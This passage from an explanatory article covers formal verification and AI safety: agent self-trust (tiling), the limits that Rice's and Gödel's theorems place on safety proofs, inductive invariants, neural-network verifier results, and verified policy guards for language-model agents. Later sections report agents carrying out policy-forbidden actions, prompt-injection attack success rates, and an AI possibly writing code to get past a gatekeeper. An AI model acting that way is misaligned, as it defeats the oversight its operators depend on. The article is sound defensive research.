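Suppose the controller could lock the valve now in the position it should have at noon. Fairness implies that this is worth as much as leaving the lock off and choosing the same position at noon. The best joint plan for now and noon is worth at least that much. The last three assumptions imply that the controller expects to carry out its part of such a plan at noon without being forced. So it has no strict preference for the lock. But it may be indifferent, so the theorem does not rule out that it locks the valve anyway.

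Demski and colleagues acknowledge that faith in the later choice is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, which might need something like the 2013 probabilities. They hope to replace both features using logical induction, but have only conjectured which conditions would be enough.

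The theorem protects the agent's way of making decisions, whatever it decides. Suppose the controller's utility function counts an explosion as a loss of a million days' output. A faster setting gains ten days' output but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion. The expected loss is one day's output, so the controller chooses the faster setting and trusts its later self to do the same. A larger penalty would lower the risk the controller accepts, but no finite penalty would lower that risk to zero. The calculation also relies on the controller's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

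| Approach | What it gives up | What the agent can trust | Does this cover every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willard's theories | The axiom that multiplication always yields a number, and sometimes the same for addition and adding one | Its own consistency, and its safety proofs up to any tangible step | Yes, within that range |
| Length limits | Proofs of more than *n* characters | A successor's shorter proofs | Yes for safety properties, if T is consistent |
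| The 2013 probabilities | Exact self-knowledge and a way to compute the probabilities | Its estimate of its own current probabilities | No |
| Logical induction | Guarantees about any particular time | Its later probabilities, to limited precision | No |
| Expected utility | Certainty about outcomes | That its later choices will be worth as much as any it could force now | No |

### Learning to trust later choices

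An agent might learn from experience how good its later choices are, instead of assuming it. Ed, a mathematics PhD student who publishes research notes online, develops this idea in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*. He first shows that errors do not build up in the proof by Demski and colleagues. If the agent expects its later choice to fall short of the best joint plan by at most ε, it expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself. He then uses a type of learning agent whose average error over time shrinks to zero.

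Further conditions are necessary. In one version, the agent's choice in one situation must carry no information about its choice in another. A second version drops this condition but guarantees only that the agent does as well as possible among a restricted set of policies, which may not include the best one. The third makes no assumption about how the values of different actions are related, but the agent must explore by trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, while making these trials an ever smaller share of its decisions.

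Exploration was a problem in an earlier attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, because an agent that sometimes experiments does not always take the action it considers best. Ed's proof avoids the problem by letting the experiments become so rare that the average loss from them approaches zero.

An average that shrinks to zero still allows infinitely many exceptions. The agent might strongly prefer to modify itself at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single modification could be permanent. Exploration is an even more serious problem for a reactor. The agent can learn the value of irreversible self-modifications from ordinary actions with the same effect, so it does not have to try the modifications themselves. But it does have to try every ordinary action, including opening every valve. The proof assumes that each combination keeps the same average reward however often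 the agent tries it, and an explosion would make that assumption false.

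## Do Gödel's and Rice's theorems rule out proving an AI system safe?

Gödel's and Rice's theorems do not rule out proving an AI system safe. They show that no single method settles every case, but a designer needs a proof about only one system and can choose one that is easy to prove things about. Several authors have still argued that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe. Their claim is broader than the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an agent has to trust its own or a successor's proofs, because it also covers engineers who verify a system from outside.

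### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem does not cover "the code is shorter than 100 lines", which is a property of the program's text and easy to check.

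Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. Suppose that a procedure D decides the property. Assume that a program that never gives any output lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can use the opposite property, which D also decides.) Let *q* be a program that has the property. To find out whether some program M halts, we write a new program that runs M and then, if M halts, does whatever *q* does. If M halts, the new program computes the same outputs as *q*, so it has the property. If M never halts, the new program never gives any output, so it lacks the property. We could therefore use D's output on the new program to determine whether M halts, but Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every M.

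*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) presents a version in the proof checker Rocq that starts from a different undecidable problem, whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

The same construction works for actions such as opening a valve. The program "solve this puzzle, then open every valve" is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a procedure that recognised every safe program would also recognise every unsolvable puzzle. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar construction in 2021 to argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Fox (2024) disputes part of their argument in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a procedure could decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral.

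### All programs or one program

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved much more complicated software correct, including an operating system. The forum post *design implement and verify* objects that the argument from Rice's theorem applies equally to the property "adds 2 numbers". No procedure can recognise every program that adds two numbers, but programmers can still write such a program and prove that it works.

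For a single program, such as the reactor's controller, decidability is trivial because either a procedure that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is correct. The engineers need to know which one is correct, and a proof would settle that.

Undecidability implies that some safe programs have no safety proof in T. Suppose a consistent T proved every safe program safe. For any program, we could then search for a safety proof while running the program to look for a violation. One of the two would eventually succeed, so we could decide the safety of every program, which is impossible. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) accepts this limit but recommends looking for a proof about the particular program, as people who verify software already do.

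The engineers can also change the program by adding a guard that inspects each command and halts the program before it carries out a forbidden one. T can prove that the guarded program never carries out a forbidden command, whatever the rest of the code does. If the original program was safe, the guard never intervenes and both versions behave identically. So every safe program has an equivalent that T can prove safe, even if T cannot prove that the original was safe and the guard unnecessary.

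A guard works only if it can recognise the bad event and prevent it. A reactor may overheat because of a command given an hour earlier. The guard would then have to block every command that might make overheating unavoidable, and the engineers would need an inductive invariant for the reactor as well as the program.

### Must a verifier be incomplete or inconsistent?

Gumbau Mezquita combines Rice's theorem with Gödel's first theorem, which shows that every consistent formal system T has some safety property it can neither prove nor refute. He concludes that a verifier working in a fixed formal system will be either "incomplete", and miss some safe AI systems, or "inconsistent", and produce false certificates.

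A consistent verifier will fail to approve some safe systems, but it can do so without ever approving an unsafe one. Its users go without some systems they could have used safely.

His account of false certificates is less accurate. A false certificate does require an inconsistent T if the certified claim is a safety property. But he defines alignment properties much more broadly, and his own example, giving an output for every input, is a liveness property. A consistent but unsound T can produce a false certificate for that. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, the earlier system U is consistent and incomplete, but it proves that a certain program stops on every input when the program really runs forever.

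A false certificate can also come from a fault in the proof verifier. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* distinguishes a verifier that accepts an invalid proof from a theory that validly proves a false statement. An engineer who treated every false certificate as a sign of inconsistency might search the axioms for a contradiction when the fault was in the verifier.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that designers must choose between two unsatisfactory logics. He says that first-order logic is too weak and "does not contain PA", while second-order logic, which can also generalise about sets and relations, has no complete method of proof. But PA in its usual form is a first-order theory, made by adding axioms about numbers to first-order logic, which has none of its own.

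The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which he cites, implies that first-order axioms for arithmetic always have models other than the natural numbers. These models can make a statement unprovable, as the structure containing Caesar did for Q, but they cannot make a proof wrong, because whatever PA proves holds in all its models, including the natural numbers. The supposed choice between logics also rests on confusing two meanings of "complete", one for methods of deduction and one for sets of axioms.

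### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's second main result concerns a rule that turns each program into a modified successor. He proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the successor has the same safety status as the original, provided the rule meets certain conditions. Two of these are that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and that its effect depends only on what a program computes. Under these conditions, whether a program keeps its safety status also depends only on what it computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

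Like Rice's theorem, the result therefore rules out only a procedure that works for every program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes, but a small example shows that this does not follow.

In this example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input. Under the modification rule, each successor first runs the original program on the input 0. If the answer is 0, the successor runs forever. If the answer is any other number, the successor runs the original on its own input and adds 1 to the result. The rule turns the program that always answers 0 into an unsafe one, and it turns a program that never answers into another that never answers, so it meets the theorem's conditions. If the first program always answers 1, its successor always answers 2, the next always answers 3, and so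 on. A short induction proves every version safe, even though the system never stops changing.

Engineers can also choose a rule that doesn't meet the conditions, such as the fixed checker discussed earlier, which accepts a modification only with a proof in T that the new program is safe. If T is consistent and the checker works, no accepted modification makes a safe program violate its safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply when designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, though he says this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. Requiring a proof is less restrictive than a fixed list because it allows any modification that has a safety proof in T.

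He also argues that an AI adequate to supervise another must be as general as the system it audits, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A small program that always halts can check a safety proof for a far more complicated system. He also argues that any verifier that finishes can examine a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, so the system could still misbehave on the rest. This is true of testing, but a proof can be based on the code. The tank proof covers infinitely many steps, and nobody has to run the controller to check it.

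### Chaitin's theorem and policy compliance

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) bases an impossibility claim on how much information a case contains, measured by its Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity.

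Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that T can prove high complexity only up to some limit. Suppose a program searches the proofs in T for one showing that a particular text has a complexity above a million bits, then prints that text. Such a program might be 10,000 bits long. If it found a proof, it would print the text, so the text's complexity would be at most 10,000 bits and the proved claim would be false. But "no program of at most a million bits ever prints this text" is a safety property, and a consistent T proves no false safety properties. So a consistent T contains no such proof, even though most texts longer than a million bits do have a complexity above a million bits.

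In Hasan's model, each case consists of an input, an AI system's output and a policy, such as a camera image, a braking command and a minimum stopping distance. For a sound T, he proves that if *n* is large enough, T never proves a statement of this form:

> This case complies with the policy, and its complexity is above *n*.

This follows directly from Chaitin's theorem, because proving "A and B" requires proving B. Hasan then concludes that no T can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. The theorem does not support that conclusion, which is about compliance alone.

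Suppose the policy requires a valve's setting to be an even number, and the system outputs a million random digits ending in 4. T can prove from the last digit that the number is even. If the number's complexity is above Chaitin's limit, T cannot prove that it is above the limit, but the engineers don't need to know the complexity.

More generally, if a calculation that always finishes can decide compliance, T can reproduce that calculation and so prove every true compliance claim, however complex the case. For example, if a given braking command satisfies a precise formula for the stopping distance, T can prove it. If the policy concerns an unlimited future, some true compliance claims may have no proof in T. This follows from Gödel's theorem and can happen even with a short, simple program.

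Hasan recommends that each output come with a proof that it complies. This is a sensible design, but if T could not prove that an output complies, there would be no proof in T to attach.

### Can an accurate and trusted system match human reasoning?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, study an AI system that judges other programs. In their main example, it has to say whether a program halts on every input, and it may answer "don't know". They use three definitions:

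- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people *trusts* the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Let A be the AI system, and suppose for simplicity that it always finishes and does not answer at random. Write a program R that asks A whether R always halts. If A answers yes, R runs forever. Otherwise, R stops immediately.

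If A answered that R always halts, A would be wrong. So if A is accurate, it does not give this answer, and R halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this argument that R halts, but A cannot give that answer. By the third definition, A does not have human-level reasoning. A more elaborate program extends the result to systems that answer at random or may never finish.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for harmful behaviour, where the program enters a harmful state if A declares it harmless. They also show that the problem remains when A only has to decide whether a program halts within *N* steps. For any *N*, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within *N* steps, again assuming that A is accurate. A still has to answer "don't know" about this program unless A itself runs for nearly *N* steps. The problem also remains if A can give probabilities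 that are wrong by up to 25 percentage points. Some program then halts with a probability of at least 99%, but A always abstains on it.

The human's advantage comes from assuming that A is accurate. The argument shows only that *if* A is accurate, then R halts, and A may be able to prove this conditional too. The added assumption lets the human conclude that R halts, just as adding Con(T) to T lets a person prove T's Gödel sentence. If A relied on the same assumption and answered that R halts, R would run forever and the assumption would be false. If the human is wrong to assume that A is accurate, the conclusion that R halts may also be false.

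A second AI system that trusted A could solve the case as easily as a person could. A person would face the same difficulty with a program that consulted a perfect simulation of that person. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans reason better than AI in general, and they distinguish their result from John Lucas's and Roger Penrose's arguments that Gödel's theorem separates minds from machines. They add that these are worst cases and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of others.

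Their theorem therefore does not stop engineers from proving an AI system safe. Engineers who use A to check programs can accept "don't know" as an answer about R. They would have a problem only if they required A to judge every program that a person who trusts A can judge.

### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose building only systems guaranteed to halt. They assume that a program called a judge can decide whether each output is acceptable for its input. An ordinary feedforward neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its inputs have *L* bits, a computer can run it on all 2^*L* possible inputs and pass each result to the judge.

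If *L* is large, that is far too many inputs to check. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that verifying such networks over all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output during use and replacing any unacceptable output with a harmless default. This guarantees that the judge would approve every output, but it may make the system less useful.

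An agent that calls a network repeatedly may never finish, even though each call does. One proposal is to add a counter or other built-in mechanism that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. Its proponents suggest a limit nearer 2^80 steps than 2^1,000,000, with perhaps 32 final states for specialists to examine. They also acknowledge that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

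If a program always halts, its safety is decidable when it has finitely many possible inputs, but not in general when it has infinitely many. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs some program M for *n* steps, and outputs a forbidden command if M has halted by then and a harmless one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it is safe exactly when M never halts. A procedure that could decide the safety of all programs that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem.

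A safety proof doesn't require the program to halt either. The tank controller runs forever, and its invariant proves it safe at every step. A time limit may be useful for other reasons, but many controllers and operating systems need to keep running.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem states that no program can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure consists of finitely many objects and the relations between them.

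For any program M, we can write a sentence describing a record of M's run from its first step until it halts. If M halts, this record is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never halts, the sentence is true in no finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually list this negation if M never halts. By running M alongside it, we could always find out whether M halts.

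Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a computer can in principle check any single finite system. But he argues that a safety guarantee for an AI system has to cover every finite configuration, because the system might modify itself into any of them.

A designer does not normally need such a guarantee. A controller with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, even if it rewrites its own code, because the new code has to fit in the same memory. A controller that can acquire more hardware needs a broader guarantee, but not a procedure that decides every claim about all finite structures. Lamport's proof about the message buffer works for a buffer of any size *b*, so it covers infinitely many finite systems. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that would confirm every true claim of this kind.

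Gumbau Mezquita's objection about the amount of computation required is stronger. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, or more than 10^2,466, so checking them one by one is hopeless. The engineers need an invariant or some other argument that covers many states at once, and they may not find one.

### What remains of the impossibility claim

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) makes a more careful claim about a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper must support every verdict with evidence that a computer can check in finite time. The table shows what such evidence can eventually confirm for three requirements.

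| Requirement | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Its published output is the same whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |

Violations of secrecy can be impossible to confirm because, of the two runs being compared, one may output something that the other never does. An observer who sees no output from the second run can't tell whether it is just slow or will never produce any.

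Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the gatekeeper misses. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. As with the earlier program that stops if T proves it never will, a gatekeeper that certifies only safe programs cannot certify this one, so the program never finds a certificate and never performs the action. It consists of the gatekeeper's certificate checker and a fixed amount of extra code, which came to between 938 and 949 characters in tests on four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. A more powerful gatekeeper would certify this program but miss another one.

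The question becomes decidable if programs may run for at most *N* steps. But a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so a gatekeeper that is right about every program must spend nearly *N* steps on some of them. Running those programs in an isolated environment would take about as long. A gatekeeper that always finishes sooner must sometimes abstain or make mistakes.

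Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small programming language, and reliable methods settled the safety of 98.2% of them. In a sample of 2.2 million longer random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps exposed every one known to be unsafe. But random programs are a poor guide to the code a capable AI system would write, especially if it were trying to get past the gatekeeper.

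A program can be hard to certify even if it never queries the gatekeeper. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and performs the forbidden action if it finds one, so certifying it would require proving the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can still do its job if a checkable set of programs includes everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse, even if the set leaves out other safe programs. For example, the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier accepts small extension programs only if it can establish that they are safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Another approach, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with a proof that the gatekeeper can check.

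Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose applying this approach to artificial general intelligence by building systems that provably meet requirements set by humans. Even if nobody understands how a system works, people could require it to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. Pérez-Acle's theorem implies that some safe actions will have no acceptable proof. This may not matter much for a reactor controller, as long as it can always find a proof for at least one adequate action in time. It matters more for a general assistant that has to run any safe program its users submit, because no gatekeeper can recognise every safe program.

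Tegmark and Omohundro also make a claim that is harder to defend, that provable safety is the only path to controlled general AI. They assume that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions are safe. Gödel's and Rice's theorems have no bearing on that assumption. It is plausible for a valve or a small program, but nobody has a precise model of how a society would respond to an AI system's advice. Melo and colleagues face the same problem with their output filter and regard defining the judge as the filter's main practical difficulty.

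## Why do verification tools fail on systems that are safe?

A verification tool usually fails on a safe system because the invariant is too weak, the approximation is too loose or the tool runs out of time. Contradictory axioms are not the cause, because they would make every claim provable. Incompleteness could in principle be the cause for programs whose data can grow without limit. But it cannot be the cause for a controller with finitely many states, or for many neural networks, because a long enough calculation settles the safety claim and the theory T can reproduce that calculation.

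### True claims that induction does not prove directly

Suppose a program has two variables, x and y, that can hold any integer, positive or negative. At the start, x is 0 and y is 1. Each step adds y to x and leaves y unchanged, so x runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The claim "x is never negative" is true.

The claim that x is never negative holds at the start. But to show by induction that every step preserves it, a tool has to check every state in which x is not negative. One such state is x = 0 and y = −5, and a step from there takes x to −5, so the induction fails.

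The program never reaches that state, because y is always 1, but the condition "x is not negative" does not constrain y. The engineers can add the condition "y is not negative". The program does not change y, and if neither variable is negative, x + y isn't either. The combined condition is therefore an inductive invariant, and it implies the original claim.

Verification researchers call a state like x = 0, y = −5 a counterexample to induction. The course notes *Counterexamples To Induction* warn that finding one does not show that the claim is false. It reveals a real violation only if the program can reach that state, so an engineer who overlooks this may look for a bug that does not exist.

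Sometimes two conditions are inductive only together. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives the example of a program in which x and y both start at 1 and each step replaces both with x + y. The claim is that y is always at least 1. Induction on this claim alone fails, because a step from x = −1, y = 1 makes both variables 0. Induction on "x is not negative" alone also fails, because a step from x = 0, y = −5 makes x negative. But if x is at least 0 and y is at least 1, their sum is at least 1, so both conditions still hold after each step.

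Programs can search for such conditions automatically. An early algorithm that Bradley describes takes each counterexample to induction and looks for an inductive condition that excludes it. If it can't express one, it adds the state to the list of bad states, since one step from there leads to a bad state. With finitely many states, this process must end with either an inductive invariant or a starting state that counts as bad. If it ends with a bad starting state, the system really is unsafe.

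Another method, *k*-induction, assumes that the claim has held for *k* steps in a row instead of one. For example, if a counter goes up to 64 and then returns to 0, ordinary induction cannot prove that it stays below 66, because 65 would lead to 66. The proof succeeds with *k* = 2 because no value leads to 65, since 0 follows 64. Bradley notes that every true safety claim about a finite system can be proved with some *k*, though that *k* may be prohibitively large. This guarantee requires the tool to ignore runs that repeat a state.

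No value of *k* works for the program that adds y to x. If y is −5, x can take the values 10, 5, 0, −5, and a higher starting value allows any number of acceptable steps before the bad one. A faster computer would not help, but the condition on y solves the problem.

### Cook's relative completeness theorem

For a large class of programs, an invariant exists even if engineers cannot find it. This follows from a theorem that Stephen Cook published in 1978 about Hoare logic, a set of rules for proving programs correct that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969.

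Hoare logic deals with claims of the form {A} S {B}, meaning that if condition A holds before program S runs, and S finishes, then B holds afterwards. It has a rule for each way of building a program. Proving a claim about one piece of code followed by another requires a condition that the first piece guarantees and the second can start from, and proving a claim about a loop requires an inductive invariant. Between these steps, the proof uses facts of arithmetic, such as "if x and y are not negative, neither is x + y".

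These rules cannot prove every true claim about programs. *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* (2025) explains why using "skip", a program that does nothing. If A is a statement of arithmetic, the claim "whatever holds before skip runs, A holds afterwards" is true exactly when A is true. Rules that proved every true claim about skip would therefore prove every truth of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

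Cook set this failure aside because it has nothing to do with programs. He assumed an oracle that decides whether any statement of arithmetic is true. *Completeness of Hoare Logic over Nonstandard Models* (2017) represents the oracle as the set of all sentences true in the structure the program works on, which for the natural numbers is true arithmetic. Cook proved that with this oracle, Hoare's rules prove every true claim about programs made of assignments, "if" statements and "while" loops, as long as the language can express the conditions the proofs need.

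*Making Relational Hoare Logic Alignment Complete* (2022) states this last requirement in terms of weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a program for a desired result is true in exactly the starting states from which the program cannot finish with a wrong result.

A language that has addition but not multiplication does not meet the requirement. Suppose a program sets *a* to 0 and adds *m* to it *n* times in a loop, then computes *b* the same way in a second loop. At the end, *a* = *b*. To prove this with Hoare's rules, we need a condition that holds after the first loop and guarantees *a* = *b* after the second. The second loop always makes *b* equal to *n* × *m*, so the condition must hold when *a* = *n* × *m* and fail otherwise. No formula that uses only addition can express this condition. The proof therefore fails even though Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition,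 is complete, meaning that it can prove every truth the language can express.

The language of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication can express every condition a proof needs, because its formulas can describe coded runs of a program. Every true claim about a program of this kind then has a proof that uses Hoare's rules and finitely many truths of arithmetic. The engineers have to rely on T, rather than an oracle, for those truths. Hoare's rules add no incompleteness of their own, so if the engineers' claim is true but has no proof, it is because T cannot prove one of those truths.

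The theorem does not help find a useful invariant. The condition "the program can reach this state" is always inductive, and arithmetic can express it, but proving that it excludes the bad states is the original problem again. The theorem also depends on the programming language. In 1979 Edmund Clarke showed that no comparable set of rules exists for some languages that combine recursion with procedures that take other procedures as inputs.

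### Neural networks

Many neural networks consist of weighted sums and units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical safety claim is that no input in some bounded region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given photograph, produces a forbidden output.

A computer can always settle such a claim if linear inequalities define the region and the forbidden outputs. Once we fix which ReLUs have a positive input, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can determine whether any input in the region fits this pattern and leads to a forbidden output. A network with *n* ReLUs has at most 2^*n* patterns, so checking them all gives an answer.

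A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible activation patterns. Verification tools therefore start with approximations that cover many patterns at once. A tool that stops without an answer has used too loose an approximation or run out of time.

A tiny network shows how a loose approximation fails. For an input *x* between −1 and 1, two units each compute ReLU(*x*), and the network subtracts one result from the other. The output is always 0, so the claim "the output never exceeds 0.2" is true.

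The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest value at each point. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method computes a range for their difference from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. It can't prove the claim because it ignores that both units receive the same *x*, and so allows for one output being 0 while the other is 1.

A better method bounds each unit with straight lines. On this region, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and at least *sx*, for any slope *s* from 0 to 1. The difference is therefore at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *sx*. With *s* = ½ this equals ½ for every *x*, and any other slope gives a looser bound. The same argument gives a lower bound of −½. These bounds are twice as tight but still do not prove the claim.

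Splitting the region at 0 solves the problem. If *x* is negative or 0, both units output 0, and if *x* is positive, both output *x*, so their difference is 0 in either case.

| Method | Smallest possible output | Largest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | 1 |
| Straight lines with the best slope | −½ | ½ |
| Straight lines after splitting at 0 | 0 | 0 |

The α,β-CROWN tool, which won the latest annual competition for neural network verifiers, adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. Large networks may require a huge number of splits.

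*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the main track, which had 3,373 problems and networks of roughly 100 to 138 million parameters. The winner proved 1,982 properties (58.8%), refuted 1,182 (35.0%) and left 208 unresolved (6.2%). The organisers counted one of its answers as wrong. The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

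| What the networks do | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a simulated drone stable | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classify sentences for a chatbot filter | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify images with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
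| Classify images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify images with VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Larger networks are not always harder to verify. Only two tools proved any of the 68 true properties of the drone network, which has 275 parameters, while four tools proved most of the properties of VGG16, which is about 500,000 times larger. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves far fewer possibilities to cover.

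The vision transformers account for more than a third of the unresolved problems. They are small, but they use the softmax function, which is not piecewise linear, so the argument about ReLU patterns does not cover them. Their benchmark also excludes images for which a simple method already gave a proof or a standard attack found a counterexample. The winner's 61.5% is therefore a success rate on hard cases, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties, but this benchmark is poor at detecting wrong proofs.

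Whether a tool fails can depend on how a network is written. One benchmark uses networks that have been rewritten to be harder to verify but still compute the same outputs, so they are exactly as safe as the originals. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes bounds without splitting, proved 28 of the 96 true properties in this benchmark, while the winner proved all 96.

Giving a verifier more time helps, but some properties still go undecided. One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of image classifiers trained to be easier to certify. Each run had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 runs (5.0%) ended without an answer. For one of the six networks, the rate was 14.3%.

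Most of the competition's problems involve running a network only once. A controller runs its network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input, so approximation errors can build up. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a separate competition for such systems.

### Agents built on language models

The networks in the competition are much smaller than language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16. Researchers who want proofs about language-model agents have therefore turned to the software around the model. For example, they can prove properties of the rules for which actions the model may take, and those proofs hold whatever the model does.

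Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a guard that checks each action an agent proposes, such as issuing a refund, before it takes effect. The guard allows an action only if all of these conditions hold:

- some rule permits this kind of action;
- the action meets every requirement that applies;
- no rule forbids it;
- no data needed for the decision is missing or malformed.

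Some rules refer to earlier events, such as a rule that an agent must look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues used Lean to prove that, for every possible history, the guard allows exactly the same actions as a separate logical definition of the policy. Their policies for retail, airline and telecom customer service contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean.

They tested five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policies forbid, and with it they carried out none. Any correct guard would block these actions, so the effect on useful work is more informative. The agents completed 72.7% of their tasks without the guard and 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When the guard refused without explanation, they completed 68.9%, a significant drop.

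In a second test, attackers inserted malicious instructions. The guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The guard in this test was not permitted to let agents change any data, which many tasks required. On telecom tasks, which rarely required such changes, task success stayed at about 75% while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

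The rules themselves can be faulty. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate written policies into rules, then used a simple program to check the rules for errors. The program repaired or rejected 36.7% of the airline rules and 13.2% of the retail rules. In one case, the policy required agents to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent was safe but no conversation could ever proceed.

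Yu and colleagues did not need a theorem prover for their checks. With the corrected rules, the share of data-changing actions that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. They contrast their approach with VeriGuard, a 2025 system that generates code to enforce a policy and uses a verifier for Python to prove that the code meets a formal contract. When the proof fails, VeriGuard uses the counterexample to revise the code and tries again.

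A verifier can also check an agent's plan before the agent acts. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a plan as a set of steps, with conditions that determine which step comes next. The verifier Dafny then tries to prove that every tool call receives valid inputs, that the plan never gets stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy. One plan for cancelling a flight checked that the booking was less than 24 hours old but not whether the passenger had already flown. Dafny can reject such a plan before any step runs.

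Verification can fail even when a suitable plan exists. In one experiment, the model had up to eight retries to correct a plan. Dafny verified 38 of 60 plans when the model had to write the whole plan at once, and 65 of 68 when it could combine smaller ready-made plans that Dafny had already verified. Policy violations often persisted through the retries when the model wrote single large plans, while the remaining failures with smaller parts were mostly syntax errors. Breaking up the proof thus removed most of the failures, much as a stronger invariant does for a program.

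If Dafny cannot verify a plan completely, a monitor still checks each action while the agent works. In tests on 207 tasks with four models, the agents never broke the formal rules, while every other method had violations in at least 7% of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. On a benchmark of long office and file-handling tasks, success rates were much lower, between 9.3% and 18.6% depending on the model.

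### What these proofs leave out

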